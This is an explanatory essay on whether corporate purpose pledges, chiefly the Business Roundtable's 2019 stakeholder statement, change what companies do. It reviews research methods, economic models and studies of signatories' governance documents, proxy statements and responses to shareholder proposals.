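# Corporate purpose pledges and whether they change what companies do

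## What a purpose pledge is and how its effect can be tested

A purpose pledge is a public statement by a company that it will serve some aim or group beyond its shareholders' profit. It may be a motto, a mission on a website, a target with a deadline or a clause in the company's charter. Customers, job applicants, investors and legislators have to decide how much weight to give such a statement. That depends on whether companies that make pledges behave differently from companies that do not, and on whether they would have done so without the pledge.

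The best-known recent pledge is the *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. The Business Roundtable (2019), an association of about 200 chief executives of large US companies, issued it on 19 August, and 181 of them signed it. They promised to lead their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders, meaning the people a company affects: customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders.

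### The statement of August 2019

The text runs to about 300 words. Meyer and Murray pointed out in *The End of Shareholder Primacy* (2019), a *Fortune* newsletter sent on the morning of the release, that it does not mention shareholders until word 250. The signatories first promise to meet or exceed customers' expectations. Employees get the longest list: fair pay, "important benefits", training for a changing world, and diversity, inclusion, dignity and respect. The signatories also promise fair and ethical dealing to suppliers, respect and environmental care through "sustainable practices" to communities, and long-term value, transparency and "effective engagement" to shareholders. They call each group "essential" and commit to deliver value to all of them, but they give no figures or deadlines and do not say which group should prevail when interests conflict.

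The Business Roundtable's *Statement on Corporate Governance* (1997) held that directors owe their "paramount duty" to stockholders and that other interests matter only "as a derivative of the duty to stockholders". This is shareholder primacy, the view that managers should run a company first of all for its shareholders. The statement still expected boards to take stakeholders such as workers and suppliers into account, on the grounds that treating them well serves shareholders in the long run. But it rejected balancing shareholders' interests against everyone else's, because a board would then have "no criterion for resolving conflicts" between them. The 2019 signatories dropped the ranking without supplying the missing criterion. If closing a plant would raise profits but ruin a town, a board following the 1997 text would close it unless the damage to the company's reputation would cost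 shareholders more. The 2019 text gives the board no way to decide.

Still, the break with the past was smaller than much of the press reported. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge, in *Making Sense of the Business Roundtable’s Reversal on Corporate Purpose*, traces the association's governance principles to 1978 and their shareholder-first wording to 1997. But Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, point to earlier Roundtable papers that make the 2019 statement look more like a return to an older position. In 1981 the association called balancing the interests of different groups an integral part of corporate decisions, and in 1990 it wanted directors to weigh stakeholders' interests carefully. In a version of the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019) for a newspaper advertisement, the signatories also affirmed that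 boards have fiduciary duties to shareholders and "must remain firmly committed" to them. Dammann and Lawrence conclude that nothing in the wording contradicts shareholder primacy. Even so, five years later the State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), a group of US state finance officials, was still complaining that the chief executives had "assumed that they knew better".

The number of signatories depends on the date and on whether one counts companies or chief executives. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) counts 240 firms on the list in November 2022. Dammann and Lawrence counted 265 signatories at the end of that year, probably because some companies appear twice under successive chief executives. Ford, Intel and UPS, for example, each have two names in the July 2022 edition of the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*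 (2019). Companies have also dropped off the list. Boeing was on it in June 2020 but not in July 2021, according to *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022). Raghunandan and Rajgopal base their main tests on the original 181 signatories because those chief executives signed before they could know how investors and the public would react, whereas the 59 firms that joined later could see the reaction first.

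### How firmly different pledges bind

A motto is the least binding kind of pledge. Employees and critics could quote Google's "Don't be evil" against the company, but it set no date or measure by which they could show that Google had failed. A general purpose statement like the Roundtable's at least names the groups the company means to serve, though the company still judges its own performance. Even Dammann and Lawrence, who defend the Roundtable's statement, agree that it creates no enforceable duty. They read it as information for investors about what a chief executive believes.

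A dated numerical target, such as a promise to halve emissions by 2030, goes further because an outsider can check it when the date arrives, though the company can usually withdraw it before then. Private certification adds another party that can refuse the company. A certified B Corp, for example, has been approved by the non-profit B Lab under B Lab's own standards. A benefit corporation, despite the similar name, is a legal form for for-profit companies that requires directors to weigh a public benefit alongside profit. Delaware, the legal home of almost 70% of the listed US signatories, adopted its version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), in August 2013, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Business Roundtable Broadens Scope of a Corporation’s Purpose to Include Other Stakeholders* (2019). Several AI companies use that form.

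This order reflects how hard each kind of pledge is to abandon, not how well the companies that make it behave. One company might live up to a motto for decades, while another might adopt the legal form and change nothing.

### Selection effects, pledge effects and kept promises

When the Roundtable's chief executives replaced the 1997 text, they made one claim about their conduct before the pledge and another about their conduct after it. On Business Roundtable's web page *Purpose of a Corporation*, they write that the old language "does not accurately describe" how they already try to create value for all stakeholders. They also write of "continuing to challenge ourselves to do more". Some signatories emphasized the first claim. Chuck Robbins, the head of Cisco, told the *New York Times*, in remarks that Dammann and Lawrence quote, that the statement reflected how the company had been thinking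 all along, and that nobody there had suddenly decided to do more for communities.

A selection effect is a difference that already existed between signatories and other companies before the pledge, while a pledge effect is a change in conduct that the pledge caused. Raghunandan and Rajgopal built their study on this distinction by asking whether signatories already treated stakeholders better than other companies did and, if not, whether they improved after signing.

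Which effect matters depends on how the pledge is used. An investor who wants to own considerate companies can use a pledge to identify them even if signing changed nothing, and Dammann and Lawrence defend the statement on roughly this ground. A legislator considering accepting pledges in place of a law needs a pledge effect. Without one, the companies that behave well would have done so anyway, and the others won't change.

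Companies that sign a pledge may also have worse records than those that don't, since a company with a poor record may have the most to gain from good publicity. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers. They suggest that signing may have been an attempt to draw regulators' attention away from such records, though they acknowledge that they cannot test the motive directly. Dammann and Lawrence measured conduct with commercial ratings and found that signatories scored higher than other companies in 2019.

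Whether a company kept a specific promise is a separate question from whether the promise changed what it did. A manufacturer might promise to halve its emissions in ten years and do so, while its whole industry also halves emissions by moving from coal to gas. In that case, the promise probably changed nothing. A competitor with the same target might cut emissions by only 30%, while similar firms in its industry cut theirs by 10%. It missed its target, but the pledge may have accounted for 20 percentage points of the cut. The 2019 statement contains no such target, so nobody can judge whether the signatories kept it without first choosing a standard they never agreed to.

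### Working out a pledge effect

In this example, which uses invented figures, researchers know what share of companies broke a workplace safety rule in the year before a pledge and in the year after.

| Share of firms breaking the rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Similar firms that did not sign | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |

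A press officer could truthfully announce that rule-breaking among signatories fell by five points after the pledge. A critic could truthfully reply that signatories are worse than their peers by 20 points. Neither number is the pledge effect. To estimate that, researchers use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among pledgers with the change among similar companies over the same period:

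(55 − 60) − (35 − 40) = −5 − (−5) = 0

Subtracting "before" from "after" within each group removes the difference that already existed between the groups, here 20 points. Subtracting one group's change from the other's then removes the effect of anything that happened to both, such as a recession or a cut in inspections. The estimated effect of the pledge here is zero. If the signatories' share had fallen to 50%, the estimate would have been −5, a five-point improvement attributed to the pledge.

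This comparison assumes that, without the pledge, both groups would have changed by the same amount. No one can observe whether that is true, because the signatories did sign. The other firms improved by five points, so the researcher supposes that signatories would have gone from 60% to 55% on their own. If signatories would have stayed at 60%, perhaps because their plants were older and harder to fix, then the pledge did bring five points of improvement and the estimate of zero is too low. The opposite error arises when companies sign after an unusually bad year. Their records would have moved back towards normal anyway, but the researcher would attribute the improvement to the pledge. Researchers often check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the pledge. If they did, the assumption is easier to believe, but a later event could still affect the groups differently.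 For a pledge made in August 2019, the pandemic could be such an event, since it began within months and affected airlines, hospitals and software companies differently.

The estimated effect depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. A fall from 40% to 35% is a fall of one eighth. If the two groups would have changed by the same proportion without the pledge, signatories should also have dropped by an eighth, from 60% to 52.5%. Their actual 55% is 2.5 points worse than that, so the estimate changes from no effect to slight harm even though the data are the same.

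Even when the assumption holds, difference-in-differences cannot detect a change that is equal among signatories and other companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal recount that in 2018 Larry Fink, the chairman of the investment manager BlackRock, warned chief executives that they must contribute to society as well as deliver financial performance or risk losing his firm's support. If that pressure improved both groups equally, the method would subtract the improvement. It would also subtract any influence the statement had on companies that never signed.

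### What each kind of study can establish

Some researchers check whether a company's own documents reflect its pledge. To find out whether signing was a real commitment or mostly public relations, Bebchuk and Tallarita collected more than 600 documents from 128 listed US signatories, including governance guidelines, bylaws and the statements that companies send to shareholders before votes. Such documents are good evidence of what a board formally accepted, but weaker evidence of how a company treats its workers, since a firm can raise wages without changing its bylaws. Companies also sometimes adopt a policy in words without changing their daily practice, which is called decoupling, and an audit of documents alone would miss it.

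Comparing signatories with other firms is a more direct way to test conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted to resemble them in size and industry, on measures such as penalties from federal agencies and carbon emissions. The result can depend on the measure. Penalties cover only the offences that an agency caught. Commercial ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, which Dammann and Lawrence use, cover more ground, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research in which such scores rise mainly with the amount that a company discloses. A comparison also settles little without a proper baseline. JUST Capital, a non-profit that ranks large US companies, points out in its *JUST Report* that signatories made up 49% of its top 100 in 2020 and 62% in 2021, and takes this as a sign that they are following through. But the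 figures would look the same if the signatories had already been climbing the ranking before 2019. The increase might also reflect growth in the list of signatories, unless JUST Capital held the list fixed.

Surveys can measure beliefs that company filings don't record. Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim measured purpose by employees' answers to four questions, such as whether they were proud to tell others where they worked, and found that companies with stronger answers tended to perform better financially later. But employees can be proud of a company that treats its suppliers badly, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal object that this method in effect treats a contented workforce as proof that a company has fulfilled its purpose.

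Only an experiment removes selection by design. If a researcher decides at random who makes a promise, the two groups should be alike beforehand, apart from chance. But nobody can order a random half of the largest US companies to sign a statement, so the subjects are more often individuals making small decisions over a short time, and applying the results to corporate boards takes some judgment.

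Researchers can sort pledges with checkable terms into kept, missed (the company openly failed) and dropped (the company withdrew the pledge or stopped reporting on it), then count each group. The counts give a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the group of past cases treated as similar to the current one. These counts do not show what the companies would have done without pledging. Any study over several years also needs a rule for companies that cease to exist. Bebchuk and Tallarita, for example, left out three signatories that other companies had bought in 2020.

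A case history follows one company's pledge through the decisions that tested it. It can show who invoked the pledge, who overruled them and what was lost as a result, details that an average over 141 firms leaves out. But people tend to write up a case because something dramatic happened, often a broken promise, so case histories as a group probably exaggerate how often pledges fail.

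## Why a pledge might bind a company, and why it might not

No court will make the Roundtable's signatories keep their promise to stakeholders, and most other purpose pledges are no easier to enforce. A company that keeps one at some expense must have a reason other than the law, such as fear of a scandal, a wish to keep its staff loyal or the convictions of its owners. Economists, lawyers and sociologists disagree about how strong those reasons are, and therefore about what companies will do after they pledge.

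### When keeping a pledge costs less than breaking it

Let c be what it costs a company to keep its pledge, p the chance that outsiders notice a breach and punish it, L the company's loss if they do, and b what the company gains from keeping faith, including better staff morale. A company that weighs only these amounts keeps the pledge when

c < pL + b

Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that keeping the pledge costs 100 and brings in 10, and that punishment for breaking it would cost 200. If the chance of punishment is 0.2, the expected benefit of keeping the pledge is 0.2 × 200 + 10 = 50, which is less than the cost, so the company breaks it. If the chance is 0.8, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 200 + 10 = 170, so the company keeps it. The decision changes when the chance of punishment is (100 − 10) / 200 = 0.45. The managers may be equally honest in both cases.

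A company also does many things for stakeholders that pay for themselves, such as replacing a machine that injures workers and keeps stopping the production line. Then c is zero or less, and the company would act without a pledge. A pledge can change what a company does only when keeping it costs more than zero but less than pL + b. In the numerical example, this means measures costing up to 50 million when p is 0.2, and up to 170 million when p is 0.8.

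Vague wording lowers p. Suppose outsiders have an 80% chance of learning that a company has cut its safety budget. If the company had promised a fixed budget, they need only compare two numbers to show that it broke its promise, so p stays close to 0.8. If it had promised to treat workers with respect, managers can reply that they still do, and critics might have only a 25% chance of convincing customers or investors otherwise. Then p is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Vagueness can also lower c, because the company can choose the cheapest reading of its promise.

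### Cheap talk and costly signals

Job applicants and investors want to know which companies mean what they promise before the promise is tested. They can learn this from a pledge only if companies that do not mean it have to give up more to make it. Economists call a statement cheap talk when an insincere speaker gives up no more than a sincere one to make it, and a costly signal when an insincere speaker would have to give up too much to imitate it.

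Suppose a pledge earns a company goodwill worth 50 million, and carrying it out would cost a sincere company 20 million and an insincere one 80 million. Only the sincere company pledges, so outsiders can trust the signal. If the wording is so loose that either company can satisfy it for 1 million, both pledge. If a third of all companies are sincere, a third of the signatories will be too, and an applicant who reads the list won't learn whether a signatory is more likely to be sincere than any other company. A high cost alone wouldn't help, because both companies would still pledge if it cost each of them 30 million.

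Song, Thakor and Quinn (2023), in *Purpose, Profit and Social Pressure*, model what happens when the public starts to punish companies that don't commit to a purpose. In their model, some firms value the purpose and others care only about profit, and employees divide in the same way. Each firm publicly commits a share of its output to the purpose and then looks for staff. Without outside pressure, the profit-only firms commit nothing, while the firms that value the purpose commit up to the point where one more dollar for it is worth exactly a dollar to the firm and its employee together. Employees can so tell the firms apart and choose one that shares their values.

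The model then adds a penalty for any firm that commits less than the most generous one. If the penalty is small, profit-only firms accept it. A larger penalty tempts them to imitate the sincere firms, which then commit more than they would like so that they remain distinguishable. Above a certain penalty, sincere firms would have to commit too much to stand out, so every firm commits the same share, which is smaller than the sincere firms would have chosen if left alone. Employees can then no longer tell from the commitment which firms are sincere.

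Song and colleagues conclude that strong pressure leaves everyone worse off, but they count only firms and their employees. They leave out other people who benefit, such as neighbours who breathe cleaner air. Total spending on the purpose also need not fall, because under pressure profit-only firms contribute something. Their point about lost information applies more strongly to the 2019 statement, because firms in the model make binding commitments, whereas the Roundtable asked only for a signature. An insincere chief executive could sign while giving up almost nothing, so it would have taken much less pressure than in the model to make the list of signatories uninformative.

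### What executives gain and lose

The condition treats a company as a single decision-maker, but executives and directors make the decisions, and a loss to the company matters to them mainly through its effect on their pay and careers. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that executives and directors gain a great deal from raising shareholder value and almost nothing from helping stakeholders beyond the point where that also helps shareholders.

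To check this, they examined 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board. On average, shares made up 56% of outside directors' pay in 2018, and no company mentioned stakeholders among its criteria for setting that pay. Performance determined 91% of the average chief executive's pay, and the goals were largely financial. Only Eastman, Duke Energy and Marriott tied the chief executive's bonus to a measured result for stakeholders. At Marriott, employee satisfaction accounted for 1% of the chief executive's pay. The largest stated weight was 19%, for employee safety at Duke Energy.

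Careers depend on shareholders too, since only shareholders elect directors. After Pennsylvania passed an anti-takeover law in 1990, some directors pleased shareholders by opting their companies out of parts of it. Over the next three years, those directors were three times as likely to gain a seat on another board as directors who kept all the protections, according to research that Bebchuk and Tallarita cite. Another study they cite found that boards were less likely to replace chief executives who consistently wrote their annual letters in terms of shareholders than those who wrote in terms of stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that a new boardroom norm could outweigh these incentives, because if norms were enough, companies would not need to give executives large share awards to make them serve shareholders.

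Bebchuk and Tallarita, with Kobi Kastiel, then looked at how directors had behaved when the law let them favour stakeholders. Most US states passed "constituency statutes" in the 1980s and 1990s, which allow directors to consider employees, suppliers and communities when deciding whether to sell the company. The three researchers read the terms of more than 100 private equity buyouts in states with these statutes between 2000 and 2019. Directors and executives had negotiated higher prices for shareholders and, often, payments or continued jobs for themselves, but they had almost never limited the buyer's freedom to dismiss workers. A few buyers promised to keep the headquarters in place or to continue local philanthropy, but the promises were vague and nobody had the right to enforce them.

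A buyout is an unusually hard test of a pledge, though, because some of the people negotiating it will soon leave and have little to fear from employees' anger. Directors who will still need their employees next year have more reason to avoid angering them.

The argument about pay is also compatible with executives keeping more pledges than its tone suggests. If breaking a promise would set off a boycott or drive away skilled engineers, the share price would fall, and an executive who owns shares would lose money. That executive has good reason to keep a pledge whenever c is below pL + b. Bebchuk and Tallarita rule out only that executives will keep a promise when breaking it would leave shareholders better off.

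### Do pledges delay regulation?

Bebchuk and Tallarita think that even a pledge that changes nothing does damage, because people who expect companies to reform themselves put less effort into demanding carbon taxes, higher minimum wages or tougher antitrust enforcement, and legislators feel less urgency to act. They point to five environmental organizations, with combined annual budgets of more than $500 million, that can spend their money on persuading chief executives or on changing the law. The budgets show how much effort pledges could divert, but they are not evidence that pledges have diverted any. In the newspaper article *'Stakeholder' Talk Proves Empty Again*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) suggest that some chief executives may have signed the Roundtable's statement to relieve the pressure for regulation, or to make themselves less accountable to shareholders.

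Martin Lipton, a corporate lawyer, had argued for decades that boards should be free to resist takeovers for the sake of employees and communities. He replied within a day of Bebchuk's first summary of the argument. *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a memo by Lipton and four colleagues at Wachtell Lipton, is short and combative, but it contains the main elements of a serious defence.

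Legislators cannot foresee every decision a company will face, and companies lobby against rules that would cost them money. The memo quotes the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Wolf, who called it "hopeless" to rely on regulation alone. Even under good laws, much of how a company treats people will depend on its directors' judgement. Directors who feel free to consider a town or a workforce will sometimes protect it when directors who serve only shareholders would not. Lipton and his colleagues hold that the law already gives boards this freedom, though Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that it does in Delaware. Boards that serve only shareholders are already trusted to choose between a dividend this year and research that may pay off in ten years, so the need to balance rival interests is not a special weakness of stakeholder governance.

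Defenders can also answer the argument about pay and careers. Wachtell Lipton names BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard among the supporters of stakeholder governance. If investors of that size voted out directors who broke pledges, the career incentives that Bebchuk and Tallarita describe would begin to give directors a reason to protect stakeholders. The two critics reply that executives are paid for shareholders' financial returns, not for meeting any other wishes shareholders may have. That was true of the pay they examined, but boards can rewrite pay contracts.

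The critics have the stronger argument on lobbying. Mayer (2020), in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, had also stressed how corporate lobbying limits regulation. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask why anyone should expect executives who fight every rule that would reduce profits to give up profits voluntarily. They add that reforms do pass despite the lobbying, citing the creation of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The memo illustrates the danger they describe, because Lipton and his colleagues call new laws "unnecessary" if companies and investors embrace stakeholder capitalism. Yet the passage that Lipton and his colleagues quote from Wolf ends with a call for new laws.

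Other defenders do not offer pledges as a replacement for legislation. In a longer response, *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, one of Lipton's co-authors, William Savitt, and the legal scholar Aneil Kovvali object to "doing nothing", although Bebchuk and Tallarita had asked for laws. Kovvali later attacked what he calls the "stark choice hypothesis", the idea that reforming companies from within gets in the way of regulating them from outside. Two scholars he criticized defend their position in *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). In *Moral Firms?*, Henderson (2023) wants companies to treat profit as a means to human flourishing and thinks this could help change the wider society, but she considers shifts in law and policy "almost certainly essential" too. Her position avoids the objection about delay, provided companies with a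 purpose support such laws, or at least do not lobby against them.

### Decoupling

A pledge can lose its connection with daily work even if nobody intends to deceive. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan, two sociologists at Stanford, argued that organizations adopt many departments, policies and stated goals because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, gains prestige even if the same money would have paid for more teaching. Meeting such expectations gives organizations legitimacy, which helps them obtain resources and survive.

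The policies an organization is expected to adopt often fit badly with its particular tasks. It could reject them, admit that they do not match its work or promise to reform, but each would risk some of its legitimacy. Strict inspection would only make the mismatch public. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect managers to let practice differ from policy. Goals become "ambiguous or vacuous", managers inspect little, and data on results disappear from view. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone else is doing their job in good faith, which the two sociologists call a logic of confidence.

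A company with a purpose pledge might appoint a head of sustainability, form a board committee and publish a yearly report while its buyers keep choosing the cheapest supplier. The committee may sincerely believe that the buyers are following the policy, while the buyers may see the policy as the committee's responsibility. In the condition, p stays low because nobody collects the information that would reveal a breach.

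Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory mostly with schools, hospitals and public agencies and did not test it on corporate pledges. They expected less decoupling where outsiders can inspect the product, as customers and governments can with a car. By that reasoning, a company's conduct should match a pledge about exhaust emissions more closely than one about respect for communities. They also argued that employees who publicly support the organization's official account of itself also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. A ceremonial pledge might therefore still have some influence on conduct.

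### Purpose as part of employees' identity

*Why Do Firms Have "Purpose"?* (Henderson and Van den Steen, 2015) gives employees a larger role. In this theory, people care about their self-image and reputation, and working for a company with a social purpose can support both. Those who value the purpose choose to work there, put in more effort and accept lower wages, so the purpose can raise profits. This works only if carrying out the purpose costs the company money. If it were free, any company could adopt it, and working for a company with a purpose would no longer distinguish an employee from others.

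If this account is right, b may be much larger than 10 million. Suppose a company's 10,000 employees each accept $7,000 a year less than a rival would pay because they believe in their company's purpose. If they would demand the difference once the company broke its word, b is 70 million. Even with a 0.2 chance of outside punishment, the right-hand side is 40 + 70 = 110, and the company keeps a pledge that costs 100. A breach is also harder to hide from employees than from customers, because employees see more of what happens inside the company.

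A company could still try to get this effort from employees without spending money on the purpose. *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort, and Firm Financial Performance* (Thakor, 2025) models owners whose employees cannot tell which of them care about the purpose and which care only about profit. An employee searches for a good project and benefits from the purpose only if the owner funds the project and it succeeds. Every owner funds projects with a high payoff, but owners who care about the purpose also fund some that lose money. If all owners offer the same wage, employees work equally hard for each of them. The profit-only owners then always earn more than the others, because they get the same effort without paying for the loss-making projects.

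When wages reveal which owners are sincere, those owners can gain overall, as long as they do not value the purpose so highly that their losses from pursuing it exceed the gains from employees' extra effort. Thakor concludes that owners who care only about profit may have reason to hide their motives, and calls the result a "bandwagon effect". Employees' beliefs therefore help hold a company to its pledge only if employees can find out whether the pledge is sincere. For a similar reason, Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim used their employee survey instead of advertised values in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019). Experiments on whether purpose makes people work harder have given mixed results.

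### Where the theories disagree

Each theory leads one to expect different things from companies that pledge.

| If this matters most | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Risk of punishment | Companies keep precise, checkable pledges more often than vague ones that cost as much |
| Executives' incentives | Conduct improves only where shareholders also gain; pay stays tied to the share price |
| Decoupling | Policies, committees and reports change while conduct does not, especially where results are hard to measure |
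| Employees' identity | People who share the purpose join and work harder, then protest or leave after a breach |
| Social pressure to pledge | Companies that pledged before the pressure grew are more distinctive than those that joined later |

Studies will most likely find that signatories behave much as they did before signing. That result would fit decoupling and the incentive argument, but it would also fit a selection effect, in which sincere companies were already doing what they promised. Signatories' records from before they signed help to distinguish these explanations.

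Company documents help to distinguish the incentive argument from decoupling. Decoupling usually involves new formal policies, but executives who see a statement as publicity have no need to rewrite their governance guidelines afterwards. Bebchuk and Tallarita's study of signatories' documents is directly relevant here.

Wages are not a reliable test of whether a company's purpose is sincere. Henderson and Van den Steen expect purpose to lower wages, but in Thakor's model sincere firms may pay either more or less than profit-only firms. Departures after a broken promise are stronger evidence that employees believed in the purpose, because those who never did would have no reason to leave over it.

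Changes in executive pay offer another test. If a company ties a large part of its chief executive's bonus to lower emissions and emissions then fall faster than at similar companies, a lack of incentives had probably held the pledge back. But Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that executives may choose targets they expect to reach anyway.

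## What Business Roundtable signatories changed in their governing documents

Most of the chief executives who signed the 2019 statement seem to have done so without a board vote. In research published in 2020, Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the press offices of 173 signatory companies whether the board, the chief executive or someone lower down had approved the decision. Of the 48 companies that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and one said the board had. Two of the 47 added that the chief executive had consulted the board or usually did so.

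Boards normally vote on a company's biggest decisions, such as an acquisition or a change of strategy. Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change much, since otherwise they would have taken it to their boards. Only 28% of the companies answered, but this probably does not exaggerate the share that held no vote, because press officers whose boards had voted for the statement had good reason to share the news. Even if every company that did not answer had held a vote, more than a quarter of those asked had not.

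A chief executive also needs no board vote to express a personal belief, which is roughly how Dammann and Lawrence read the statement. Bebchuk and Tallarita reject this explanation because the Roundtable announced that signatories were committing to lead their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders, which is a promise about what the company will do.

### The commitment hypothesis and the PR hypothesis

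In 2022 Bebchuk and Tallarita published a larger test, based on the documents of 128 listed US signatories over the two years after the statement. They compared two explanations for signing. Under the "commitment hypothesis", the signatories meant to treat stakeholders better, so workers, suppliers and communities should see improvements, and companies should write the new purpose into the documents that guide their boards. Under the "PR hypothesis", the chief executives wanted to look good to a public that increasingly cared about corporate responsibility, and to relieve pressure for regulation, so they would run their companies as before and leave the documents unchanged.

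Corporate governance guidelines are the best place to look for a difference. Boards usually approve them, they often state whom directors should serve, and companies revise them frequently, so adding a sentence about stakeholders would have taken little effort. Of the 128 companies, 105 updated their guidelines in the two years after the statement. Only nine changed the language on corporate purpose, while 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple issued a new version on 19 August 2020, the statement's first anniversary, and kept a sentence saying that the board looks after shareholders' long-term interests, without mentioning anyone else's.

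Bebchuk and Tallarita also classified all 128 sets of guidelines, whether or not the company had updated them. They report results for three groups of companies, and the combined totals are as follows.

| What the guidelines tell directors | Companies |
|---|---|
| Serve shareholders | 73 |
| Serve "the company", or consider stakeholders as a way of serving shareholders | 36 |
| Consider stakeholders, without clearly ranking them below shareholders | 7 |
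| Nothing about purpose | 12 |

S&P Global was one of the few companies to add something. It told directors in a new paragraph that addressing other stakeholders' concerns also advances shareholders' interests. General Motors and Walmart had similar language. Bebchuk and Tallarita call this approach "enlightened shareholder value" and see no practical difference between it and shareholder primacy, because a board that cared only about shareholders would also look after workers whenever doing so benefited shareholders. Two of the seven companies in the third row, Cummins and International Paper, already had their wording before 2019. Both are incorporated in states whose laws let directors consider stakeholders.

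Some of the classifications are debatable. Bebchuk and Tallarita count CF Industries, a fertilizer maker, among the companies that put shareholders first, although its guidelines also give the board the goal of keeping the company healthy for customers and employees. Texas Instruments and MetLife are in the same group because they refer to the interests of the company and its shareholders, a phrase their lawyers could have copied from state law without much thought. But reclassifying such companies would not affect the finding about change. The 128 companies made only nine revisions of any kind, so the statement can have led at most 7% of them to rewrite their purpose. That limit holds even though the study has no comparison group of non-signatories.

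### Bylaws, proxy statements and directors' pay

Bylaws are legally binding, and a board can usually amend them without shareholder approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita searched all 128 sets of bylaws for words such as "stakeholder", "supplier" and "community". They found only one relevant passage. It is in Procter & Gamble's bylaws, which describe the interests of the company and its employees as inseparable and authorize the board to set up profit-sharing and pension plans. By contrast, AECOM's bylaws mention shareholders 378 times.

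That contrast is weaker evidence against the signatories than it looks, because bylaws mostly contain rules about meetings, votes and officers, and would rarely mention workers even at a company that treats them well. Still, the signatories could have adopted a modest bylaw that the corporate lawyer Neil Whoriskey proposed two months after the statement. It would have made boards consider customers, suppliers and communities where their interests fitted with long-term shareholder value, and he designed it to comply with Delaware law. None of the 128 companies can have adopted his text, since the search found no mention of suppliers in any of their bylaws.

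Companies also send shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting, explaining what shareholders will vote on and how the board governs the company. In the year after the signing, 109 of the 128 companies did not mention the Roundtable's statement in their proxy statements, except where a shareholder's proposal forced them to. Of the 19 that did, ten added that they had followed its principles for a long time. None said that signing would lead them to do anything differently. This is fairly good evidence that boards gave the Roundtable's statement little weight, because a company would normally promote a new commitment in its proxy statement.

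Signatories continued to tie directors' pay to shareholders' interests after the statement. The guidelines of 70 companies contain principles on director pay, all meant to align directors with shareholders, usually by having them own stock. Among the 27 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board, shares and similar awards made up an average of 62.5% of directors' pay in 2020. Bebchuk and Tallarita found no signatory that tied any directors' pay to a result for stakeholders.

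They did not examine executives' pay in this study, where the documents may have changed more. *Five Years of Failure following Redefinition of The Purpose of Corporation* (2024), a letter from 14 state treasurers attacking the Roundtable's statement, cites a finding that over three-quarters of S&P 500 companies used diversity measures in executive pay in 2023. The figure includes companies that never signed the statement, so it does not show that the statement caused companies to adopt these measures. Still, looking only at directors' pay would miss a large change in what companies put in writing.

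### What companies told shareholders who took the pledge seriously

Bebchuk and Tallarita found 42 shareholder proposals about carrying out the statement, submitted to 26 signatories for the 2020 and 2021 annual meetings. Many asked the board to report on whether the company needed to change its governance. The more ambitious ones asked Bank of America, BlackRock, Chevron and Goldman Sachs to become public benefit corporations. They also asked Amazon and FedEx to put ordinary employees on their boards, and Marriott to base part of its executives' pay on results for stakeholders.

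No company supported a proposal. Fifteen asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for permission to leave proposals off the ballot. Twenty-seven proposals went to a vote, and the boards recommended voting against all of them. Seventeen of the 26 companies argued that they already followed the statement's principles. Apple told the SEC that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy". Citigroup described the statement as a record of its current practices, and Johnson & Johnson wrote that it did not need to take "any action whatsoever" to implement the statement.

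JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, chaired the Roundtable when the statement came out. The bank asked to exclude three proposals. For one, its lawyers drew up a four-page chart to show that there was "virtually no difference" between the statement and the bank's earlier documents. In response to the proposal that it become a public benefit corporation, the bank argued that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider stakeholders as long as this does not conflict with shareholders' interests, and it quoted the Roundtable's statement as an example. On this reading, a signatory would still put its shareholders first if their interests conflicted with a town's.

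Lawyers had a tactical reason to argue this way. SEC rules let a company leave out a proposal that it has already substantially implemented, so a company had a better chance of excluding one if it claimed to follow the statement fully already. Each letter is therefore not necessarily a frank account of what the chief executive was thinking in August 2019. But a company takes a legal risk if it misleads the SEC, and many boards made the same argument directly to their shareholders. A company that had planned to do much more for stakeholders could also have opposed a proposal and described its own plans instead. Bebchuk and Tallarita found no company that expected to make significant changes.

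### The Roundtable's reply

The Roundtable did not dispute what the documents contained. *America's top CEOs didn't live up to their promises* (Colvin, 2021), a *Fortune* article about a draft of the second study, quoted a Roundtable spokeswoman who called it "deeply flawed" to suppose that the statement required new bylaws, new guidelines or support for certain shareholder proposals. She said the signatories believed that a business cannot do well for its shareholders over the long term without investing in its other stakeholders. That view fits existing corporate law, so companies did not need to amend their documents.

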